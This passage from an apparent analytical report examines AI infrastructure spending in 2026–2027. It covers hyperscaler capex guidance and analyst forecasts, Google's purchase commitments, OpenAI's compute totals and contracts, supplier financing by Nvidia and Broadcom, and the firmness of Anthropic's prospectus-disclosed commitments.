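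Microsoft cut its capex forecast to $170 billion in October because of late deliveries. It rents some of its GPUs from other cloud companies, and some of those contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Hood had told investors in July to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the quarter to September. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), about a tenth less than Hood's figure. IREN, a neocloud that supplies Microsoft, also pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue into 2027.

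These delays suggest that Microsoft has enough customers but too little working capacity. But EconoTimes also relays reports that Microsoft was reviewing its dealings with specialist AI clouds, and a buyer with doubts about a supplier has less reason to press it to deliver quickly. Under the old accounting, the four companies' October total would have been about $735 billion to $755 billion, so the published totals understate how much their plans grew after January.

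### What they expect in 2027

The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects spending growth to speed up in the first half of the year, partly because memory and storage cost more and some deliveries were delayed from 2026. Some of its extra spending will therefore go towards equipment it had already planned to buy.

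Meta's reported capex will never include most of the construction cost of some data centres it plans to use. It has promised to invest 20 per cent of the $41 billion cost of projects in Texas and Louisiana, and other investors are to put up the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will start paying rent on the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

Fitzgerald thinks combined capex will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would be 35 to 39 per cent more than the October guidance for 2026. That seems a fair reading of "significantly", though half as much growth would also fit the word.

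### Google's $924 billion of purchase commitments

Google's signed contracts are firmer evidence about the years after 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Alphabet's quarterly filing, that Google had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. These are contracts to buy goods or services later, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. The sum is about four and a half times Google's own capex guidance for 2026 and exceeds the guidance of all four companies together. Google had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun.

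If Google abandons a purchase commitment, the supplier can demand payment or sue, whereas a chief executive who abandons an ambition voiced in a speech suffers some embarrassment. The total also covers existing contracts and appears in a filing that Alphabet's finance chief signed, so the safe harbor for forecasts offers little legal protection if the total is wrong. Google's suppliers are likely to insist on payment because they spend their own money relying on these contracts.

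The total still isn't a forecast of Google's data-centre spending. It includes video rights, which are unrelated to compute, and electricity, which is a running cost. Some of the hardware will go to other companies, because Google now sells complete systems built around its TPUs. Google's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The commitments extend past 2031, and a supplier may agree to postpone an order to avoid a long dispute with its largest customer. The commitments also reflect what Google expected when it signed them, and its expectations may have changed since.

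Customers had signed contracts that should bring Google $567.7 billion of revenue. That equals about 61 per cent of Google's purchase commitments, and search advertising and YouTube will help pay for the rest. Some of the contracted revenue comes from companies with ties to Google, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

Rijo reports that Google has guaranteed $98.5 billion of other firms' obligations for data centres and power equipment. Google must pay if the data centres' tenants don't. It may never have to pay anything, but tenants are most likely to default in a slump, when Google's own cloud business would also be losing customers.

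AI developers have also made very large purchase and lease commitments. Anthropic's came to $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding that figure to Google's total would overstate future compute, because developers rent much of their capacity from hyperscalers and some of the same chips would be counted twice.

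### Why analysts' forecasts for 2027 differ

The companies describe their 2027 capital spending in general terms, and analysts' best-known estimates of it range from $1.04 trillion to $1.64 trillion. The investment bank Jefferies gave the lowest figure in November as the average market expectation for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That figure is 41 to 44 per cent above the October guidance.

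TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that nine companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60 per cent from an estimated $957 billion in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists them as the same four plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

Most of the $490 billion gap between the two forecasts comes from the five extra companies that TrendForce includes. If the four large American companies grew at TrendForce's overall rate, they would spend about $1.17 trillion, or $130 billion more than the consensus. The other five would account for the remaining $360 billion. TrendForce may expect different growth from each company, but this rough split suggests that about a quarter of the gap reflects disagreement about the largest spenders.

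Morgan Stanley expects eight companies to spend $1.641 trillion, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026). That is about $110 billion more than TrendForce expects from nine. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2028 is only 7 per cent higher, at $1.760 trillion, and the bank warns that new requirements for data-centre developers could push some construction into 2029. If that forecast is right, these companies' spending would have to grow by 31 to 51 per cent a year after 2028 to reach the $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year that Kress of Nvidia forecast for 2030. Kress's forecast covers the whole world, so other buyers could make up some of the difference, but they would have to spend on a scale that few companies outside this group have approached.

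These analysts all draw on the companies' own earnings calls, so their agreement that spending will grow by about 40 per cent or more adds little to what Amazon and Google have already said. The accuracy of earlier forecasts of this kind is a better test of these forecasts' reliability.

### How much of the increase is price

TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 per cent, partly because complete servers and scarce components, especially memory, had become more expensive and some suppliers were asking for prepayment, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Based on TrendForce's estimate of 2026 spending, the revision adds about $96 billion to the 2027 total, but some of that money will not buy additional equipment.

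An illustrative example shows how much this can matter. If spending rises by a share *s* and prices by a share *p*, the quantity bought rises by

(1 + s) / (1 + p) − 1

Suppose that spending rises by 60 per cent and server prices by 20 per cent. The number of servers bought then rises by one third (1.6 / 1.2 − 1), so a company that bought 100 last year would get 133 this year, not 160. If it also pays 5 per cent of this year's budget as deposits on servers that will arrive next year, it would get about 127 this year. The deposits bring capex forward without changing how much equipment the company eventually gets.

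TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by about 92 per cent in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while shipments grow by almost 36 per cent. Average revenue per server would therefore rise by about 41 per cent. Some of that increase reflects buyers moving to larger systems with newer chips. Because each of these systems does more work, a company could pay 41 per cent more per server and still get more compute for its money.

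For some sellers, revenue growth still seems to come more from selling more servers than from charging higher prices. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year, mainly because it sold more of them. Across all kinds of server, however, the research firm IDC found that revenue rose by 52 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while the number sold rose by only 15 per cent.

Converting capex into gigawatts is just as risky. Epoch AI put the typical cost in late 2025 at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, $730 billion would pay for about 24 GW, while Amodei put the whole industry's construction in 2026 at 10 to 15 GW. Higher prices explain some of the difference, as does spending on ordinary cloud servers, Amazon's warehouses and buildings that will open in later years. Microsoft is unusual in reporting capacity as well as spending. It added a gigawatt in the quarter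 to June and expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years, or about 41 per cent growth a year.

### Can the hyperscalers pay for it?

Until recently the four companies paid for their data centres out of the cash their businesses produced and had plenty left over. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

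Alphabet, Google's parent company, can report a large profit while spending more cash than its operations generate. It pays for servers upfront, but its accounts spread the cost over the six years it expects them to last. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company earned $26.2 billion for its ordinary shareholders in the third quarter, while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own shares. The deferred costs are already reducing its profits, with depreciation of property and equipment 49 per cent higher than a year before.

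Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion in the quarter and put $3.2 billion into inventory, much of it presumably TPU systems that it will sell. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero. But its guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Its operations brought in an average of about $42 billion a quarter in the first nine months. If they bring in the same amount in the fourth quarter, capex would exceed operating cash flow by $21 billion to $31 billion, even without another fine.

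The same calculation for 2027 gives a rough idea of how much the four companies may have to raise. They spent roughly $640 billion on capex in the year to September and had $62 billion left, so their operations produced around $700 billion in cash. The true figure is somewhat lower, because some capex consists of leases that companies pay for over many years. If that cash grew by 13 per cent, as Alphabet's did over nine months, and capex reached the consensus of $1.04 trillion, the gap before dividends would be about $250 billion. If it grew by 30 per cent, as Microsoft's did in the quarter to June, the gap would be about $130 billion. The companies are large and have strong credit, so they could probably borrow either amount, but they would need lenders and shareholders to agree to the buildout in a way they did not in 2025.

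Jefferies noted in November that spreads on corporate bonds and credit default swaps had widened markedly. A bond's spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond, and a credit default swap's spread is the price of insurance against default, so both rise when investors see more risk. Jefferies also saw signs that investors were less willing to finance AI projects, and thought the credit market could turn the investment cycle. Its strategist Christopher Wood suggested that the AI capex race might peak in 2026, or at least pause for a mid-cycle adjustment.

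Wood's suggestion seems at odds with the $1.04 trillion consensus that his own bank reported. If he means that spending will peak in 2026, his view conflicts with the plans of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If he means that the growth rate will peak that year, most forecasters already agree. TrendForce, for example, expects growth to slow from 106 per cent in 2026 to 60 per cent in 2027.

Shareholders have also been nervous about AI spending. *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 per cent in after-hours trading on its October results. *Amazon Puts a Million Robots Behind Its AI Ambitions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the same concern around Amazon's results the next day. Microsoft's shares, by contrast, rose by more than 6 per cent at one point after it trimmed its capex and forecast faster growth in Azure,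 its cloud business. Microsoft told investors that it could keep investing without selling bonds or shares, and called itself a "safe haven" among hyperscalers.

The companies' main reply is that demand for capacity exceeds supply. Hood said in July that this had been true for several quarters, and that when engineers got more out of existing chips, Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the quarter. Those sales are better evidence of demand than a waiting list, because customers paid. Azure's revenue grew by 48 per cent in the quarter to September, against guidance of about 45 per cent. Amazon told analysts that its cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and said of its spending, "We can fund this plan."

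Microsoft's order book supports the reply less than it seems to. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that customers had contracted for $677 billion of future business by the end of September, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. But the total had stopped growing since July, when it was $678 billion. The July total was up 84 per cent in a year, but only 25 per cent without OpenAI, whose ability to pay depends partly on its investors. However, Microsoft says that nearly 90 per cent of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that do not build frontier models.

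Meta cannot make the same argument about paying customers for Muse, its AI model. It says that Muse takes a great deal of compute to run. It expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once its sources of revenue are large enough.

A shortage today also doesn't prove that a server will remain profitable for six years. When an analyst asked about overbuilding, Hood said Microsoft could slow down. About two thirds of its capex goes on chips and other short-lived equipment with fairly short lead times, and it can leave a building empty until demand appears. That flexibility protects Microsoft's shareholders, but it means that guidance for 2027 could fall quickly if demand weakened. Google would find it harder to stop because it has $924 billion of purchases under contract. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said everyone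 in the industry was reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but had no doubt about the long-term direction.

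## What AI developers' contracts and investor documents show

Two customers account for a large share of the orders behind the hyperscalers' plans. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud arm had under contract at the end of September. OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon. If either developer has overestimated its needs, Amazon's order book overstates demand too. Anthropic described its contracts in a share-offering prospectus in October and November 2026. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its plans are known from a livestream, remarks to investors and press reports of private documents.

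### OpenAI's four totals

Altman gave the largest figure in an October 2025 livestream, $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW of AI infrastructure. OpenAI expected to spend this between 2025 and 2033, according to *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026), and in November Altman described it as commitments over the next eight years. The sum worried investors because OpenAI's 2025 revenue was only about $13 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030.

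In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's forecast for its compute spending had risen again, to $750 billion by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, links the increase to intense competition for compute, while 史 attributes it to new agreements with cloud suppliers and more work on OpenAI's own sites. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*, the *Financial Times* reported in September that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal gave a higher figure of $856 billion.

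| Date | Total | Audience | Period | What it counts | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | the public | about eight years, to 2033 | AI infrastructure | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | investors | to 2030 | compute | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | the press, through unnamed sources | to 2030 | compute | $150 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | parties to a computing deal | 2026–2030 | compute and infrastructure | $171 billion |

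The averages for the last three rows assume five years of spending, from 2026 to 2030.

### Did OpenAI really cut its plans?

Between October and February, OpenAI's total fell by 57 per cent, but the yearly average fell by only 31 per cent. Leaving out the last three years accounts for $525 billion of the $800 billion difference. The other $275 billion includes anything OpenAI had counted as infrastructure but not as compute, so the real reduction was probably smaller.

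It may even have been zero, because a growing company spends more in later years. If spending grows by a share *g* each year from 2026 to 2033, the first five years account for this share of the eight-year total:

((1 + g)⁵ − 1) / ((1 + g)⁸ − 1)

If spending grew by 20 per cent a year, 45 per cent of the original $1.4 trillion, or about $630 billion, would have been spent before the end of 2030. With growth of 30 per cent, the amount would have been about $530 billion. Friar's $600 billion lies between the two. OpenAI has not published a yearly schedule for the $1.4 trillion, so outsiders cannot settle the question, but the February figure is weak evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence.

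The increase since February is more likely to be real, since all three later totals end in 2030. The rise from $600 billion to $856 billion is 43 per cent, but Stan cautions that the July presentation may count things that Friar's figure left out. The $750 billion forecast helps to estimate how much those things add. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that the forecast was still current on 9 September, when the *New York Times* repeated it and quoted an unnamed source on OpenAI's severe shortage of compute. If $750 billion and $856 billion describe the same plan, $106 billion of the apparent rise comes from a wider definition and $150 billion from buying more compute, a like-for-like increase of 25 per cent. OpenAI's forecast of its 2030 revenue rose by about the same proportion in those months, from just over $280 billion to $350 billion, which suggests that OpenAI sets its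 compute budget largely by the sales it expects.

In its July presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026. To reach $350 billion by 2030, revenue would have to grow 77 per cent a year, and would total about $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than its business generated, $27 billion less than it had projected in May. Revenue and this shortfall together come to a little over $1 trillion, enough to cover $856 billion of compute and infrastructure plus staff and other costs. The plan is arithmetically possible but leaves little room for slower sales. Spending can rise while the cash shortfall falls because partners pay for much of the construction.

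At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, $171 billion would pay for an average of 11 to 17 GW. That would be a very large amount of compute for one company, but less than a tenth of the 250 GW that Altman reportedly gave his staff as a goal for 2033.

### Stargate, from joint venture to leases

OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 with SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. The partners planned to form a joint venture that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. They aimed to build 10 GW of capacity.

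The joint venture made little progress. OpenAI instead arranged each campus separately, with different partners, and used the Stargate name for many of them. At the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle rents them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity from Oracle. This arrangement required much less of OpenAI's own capital but gave it less control over design and timing.

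In December 2025 Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), although Oracle said at the time that it was meeting its contractual milestones. By June 2026 OpenAI and its partners had halted projects in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand the Abilene site, while construction continued at other Stargate sites.

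Many other projects resemble Stargate in this respect. The research firm GlobalData, cited by MEED, tracked 583 data-centre projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 526 of them had not reached construction, and GlobalData thought only 31 of those were highly likely to do so. Most of the rest had not failed, since a large site needs years of permits and grid studies before construction. But the total value of announced projects, $1.4 trillion for 2025 alone, is a poor guide to how much will be built.

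In mid-2026 OpenAI changed its approach in two ways. In Georgia it took charge of design and development for the first time. 李 reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* that Katti, OpenAI's compute strategist, said the company had learned enough from two or three generations of data centres to build faster and more cheaply. OpenAI also hired Brent Mayo, who had helped to build xAI's data centres. 史 reports that his main job is to make sure cloud partners finish OpenAI's data centres on time, but that he will also work on the Georgia project. In Ohio, by contrast, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus that another company will own and run.

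The Ohio campus alone nearly matches the original Stargate in capacity and price, but construction is due to continue until 2032, three years after the original programme was supposed to end. So far, OpenAI's totals have been a better guide to its intentions than its dates, locations or choice of partners. News reports since the November 2026 elections say the company is rethinking its plans again.

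### OpenAI's main contracts

Oracle has agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of data-centre capacity, most of it still under development. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that 4.5 GW of this would cost about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, or $13 billion a year per gigawatt, well within Amodei's range. This contract would equal half of the $120 billion a year that Friar's February figure implied.

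Oracle must spend heavily before OpenAI pays it. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion in net cash on capital expenditure in its 2027 fiscal year and plans to raise around $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. Oracle's customers had contracted for $638 billion of future business, more than four times the total a year earlier. CoreWeave, which also supplies OpenAI, had negative free cash flow of $5.7 billion in a single quarter. OpenAI's suppliers could run short of money and deliver late, even if OpenAI wants every gigawatt it has ordered.

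OpenAI's contract with Amazon began in November 2025 at $38 billion over seven years. In February 2026 they expanded it to $138 billion over eight years, including 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI has also committed to spending an additional $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure, with no published timetable. That would average $50 billion a year over five years but $25 billion a year over ten, so the total is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI expects to grow.

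The Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total $688 billion, more than the $600 billion figure Friar gave investors for the years to 2030. The two figures are compatible only if a good part of the contracted spending comes after 2030.

Adding up announcements can also count the same capacity twice. In November 2026 the neocloud TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). TensorWave expects to deliver the first chips in early 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The deal is part of the partnership for up to 6 GW that OpenAI and AMD announced in October 2025, so it adds nothing to the total. However, about 8 per cent of the 6 GW is now under contract, with a named supplier and expected delivery dates.

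The Georgia project is less settled. Georgia Power is to provide the 3.2 GW in stages from 2028 to 2032, beginning with a few hundred megawatts. Katti would not disclose what OpenAI paid to reserve the power but called it a considerable sum, large enough for the utility to expand with confidence. OpenAI is still looking for partners to help finance and develop the site, so the campus may end up on another company's balance sheet.

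### When a chip maker finances its customer

A supplier can help a customer buy its products by investing in the customer, lending to it or guaranteeing its debts. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. The full investment would have averaged $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's estimate for the Ohio site implies sales of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, so the investment would in effect have funded between 21 and 28 per cent of OpenAI's payments to Nvidia. Nvidia would have recorded the full payments as revenue and received OpenAI shares in return for its investment.

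Nvidia never turned the letter into a binding contract for the full sum. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, without releasing the money in stages tied to each gigawatt. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. It could sell the shares to help pay for the chips.

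Nvidia is using its credit to help SB Energy borrow against OpenAI's rent for a data-centre campus in Ohio, because lenders might doubt that OpenAI can pay for 20 years. It is supporting the first 4.25 GW. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Two weeks before the announcement, Nvidia was weighing support of $250 billion, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments*. It seems to have negotiated a smaller commitment, though sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that it could still extend the support to the whole campus.

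Critics say such deals make demand look larger than it is. The short seller Jim Chanos compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent its customers billions of dollars in the late 1990s. When those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the sales. If OpenAI orders chips because Nvidia is sharing the cost, the order is partly Nvidia's bet on OpenAI, so it is not independent evidence of demand.

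Nvidia told analysts in a November 2025 memo that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. A stronger argument is that chips were scarce. Huang said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70 per cent of demand. If he was right, another buyer would have taken any chips that OpenAI could not afford, so Nvidia's help affected who got the chips more than how many it sold. OpenAI's revenue, about $36 billion this year, also comes from people and businesses that use its products, whereas many of Lucent's customers had built networks that few people used.

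The scarcity argument works well for 2026 sales but not for orders that run to 2030. Nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce when the Ohio buildings need filling, and by then factories may need subsidised orders to stay busy. The Ohio guarantee also makes Nvidia's 2025 memo look dated, since the possible payment of $105 billion is nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue for a whole quarter. Nvidia may still find the risk worthwhile, because it expects its chip sales for the first 4.25 GW to exceed that amount. It would do badly only if OpenAI left before buying most of the chips, and Nvidia would then also be short of other customers.

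### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, is stronger evidence than anything OpenAI has made public. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving it meant to deceive them.

The October version of the filing left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, and journalists calculated different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave at least $475 billion for cloud contracts and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The filing's measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next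 to $321.4 Billion*, so the total depends on which ones a reader adds. Anthropic supplied a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and expects $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030. That averages $106 billion a year until 2030, and the rest of the $900.9 billion averages about $30 billion a year over the following 15 years. The later average is lower because Anthropic has not yet ordered most of its compute for the 2030s, so it does not show that the company expects to need less.

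OpenAI's July projection of $171 billion a year is much larger, but it includes purchases that OpenAI had not yet contracted for. Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google TPU capacity that the company expects to buy between 2028 and 2031. If Anthropic spends three quarters of that before 2031, its average would be about $130 billion a year. Later orders could close the rest of the gap with OpenAI's projection.

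Between December 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet begun grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. New and amended agreements then added about $245 billion. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so measuring the buildout by developers' own capital spending would miss nearly all of Anthropic's part in it.

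### What caution cost Anthropic

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considered possible. The prospectus suggests that this was too cautious for 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its compute needs. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, and it had to rent extra capacity at short notice.

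The short-term capacity cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one, though $2.0 billion of charges for matching charitable donations also contributed. A compute shortage therefore raises a developer's costs as well as losing it customers, which gives Anthropic a reason to order capacity earlier than it used to.

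If Anthropic still plans for a pessimistic case, that case now assumes much higher revenue. Its compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter. At that ratio, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year until 2030 to cover the contracts it has already signed, compared with a current annual rate of $68 billion.

Anthropic has reduced its exposure to weak demand by ordering buildings before chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips separately. It describes the aim as securing data-centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". Its leases with the chip designer Broadcom last five years, so it can choose not to renew them if demand is poor. However, some of its power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years and require payment whether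 or not it uses the capacity. At some sites it also pays for the gas used by on-site power plants, with no cap on the cost. In a long slump, it could be paying for electricity supplies while having few chips to use them.

### Anthropic's suppliers lend to it too

Anthropic, like OpenAI, depends on supplier financing. Broadcom, which helps to design Google's TPUs, may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion by buying its notes. The money goes towards Anthropic's rent on the chips, and the debt accrues 9 per cent interest without requiring cash payments, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). After five years, Anthropic would owe $1.54 for each dollar of rent it borrowed this way.

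Lenders have also provided about $35 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic leases, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* includes the $35 billion in nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout. It describes this debt as a good test of how willing investors are to lend against an AI company's future revenue, since lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's sales took off. But Broadcom guarantees more than four fifths of the chip debt, so many of the lenders were relying on its finances as much as on Anthropic's prospects.

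Cloud companies have also bought shares in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion by 2025 and in April 2026 promised $25 billion more, most of it conditional on milestones, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If Amazon pays in full, the $33 billion will equal 30 per cent of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon, a slightly higher percentage than Nvidia's proposed share of OpenAI's chip bill. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia offered up to $15 billion between them alongside Anthropic's $30 billion order for Azure, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Not all of this money will go on compute, but the criticism of Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI still applies. So does the defence, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion shows substantial demand from customers.

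### Anthropic's customers can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend very little with it compared with what it has committed to spend with suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with limited or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. That equals 1.2 per cent of its $900.9 billion of commitments, whereas Google's contracted revenue equals about 61 per cent of its purchase commitments.

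Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Lawyers routinely list plausible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic's managers expect trouble. The discounts Anthropic is offering to customers who accept multi-year minimums are more informative, because it would have less reason to offer them if it felt sure those customers would stay.

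### Which contracts are firm

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in AI commitments on 2 November. Of this, $213.8 billion came from contracts that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions being met before they began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) gives the same figure. The other $681.6 billion, 76 per cent of the total, is more firmly committed.

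Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon are among the firmest. Both contain a true-up clause, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Its contract with Microsoft lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft has recently received some of its own rented GPUs late, so Anthropic could become entitled to cancel some capacity.

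Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion, but commits Anthropic to far less. SpaceX disclosed the terms in May 2026, in the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any moment. Further deals up to October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029. If the later deals can be ended on the same terms, SpaceX would account for more than half of Anthropic's $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable contracts.

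The SpaceX contract gives Anthropic more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 MW of capacity, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). This is unexpected given Musk's plans, because a company aiming for 50 million H100-equivalents would not normally rent so many chips to a competitor. SpaceX may have wanted steady income before it sold shares, or xAI may have had more chips than it could use.

| Contract | Size | Period | What could end, reduce or delay it |
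|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | little; Anthropic pays for any shortfall in use |
| Anthropic and Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to June 2033 | a breach by Microsoft, or late capacity |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, first contract | up to $45 billion | to May 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |
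| OpenAI and Oracle | 6 GW | about five years for 4.5 GW | unfinished sites and Oracle's need for funds |
| OpenAI and Amazon | $138 billion | eight years | exit terms not public |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | not public | no public schedule, so payments could come slowly |
| OpenAI and SB Energy, Ohio | about 8 GW | 20 years | permits and financing; rent starts as capacity opens |
| OpenAI and Georgia Power | 3.2 GW | in stages, 2028–2032 | partners still to be found for the data centre |

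Even under the firmest of these contracts, suppliers could not rely on courts to collect everything they were owed. Anthropic had about $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, enough to cover roughly two years of payments at the present rate. If its sales collapsed, Google and Amazon would probably accept smaller or later payments for the 2030s, because a bankrupt Anthropic would pay them less and they would have to find other customers for their data centres.

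## What satellite images and building permits show

A contract for computing capacity is of little use until the data centre is built. Several organisations track construction by comparing satellite images of the sites with permits and companies' promised dates. Epoch AI publishes its findings for free, while the research firms SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell theirs. In 2026, SynMax and SemiAnalysis disagreed about whether the American buildout was running late.

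### From cooling fans to computing power

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre gives a good idea of how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate power and compute from pictures of that equipment.

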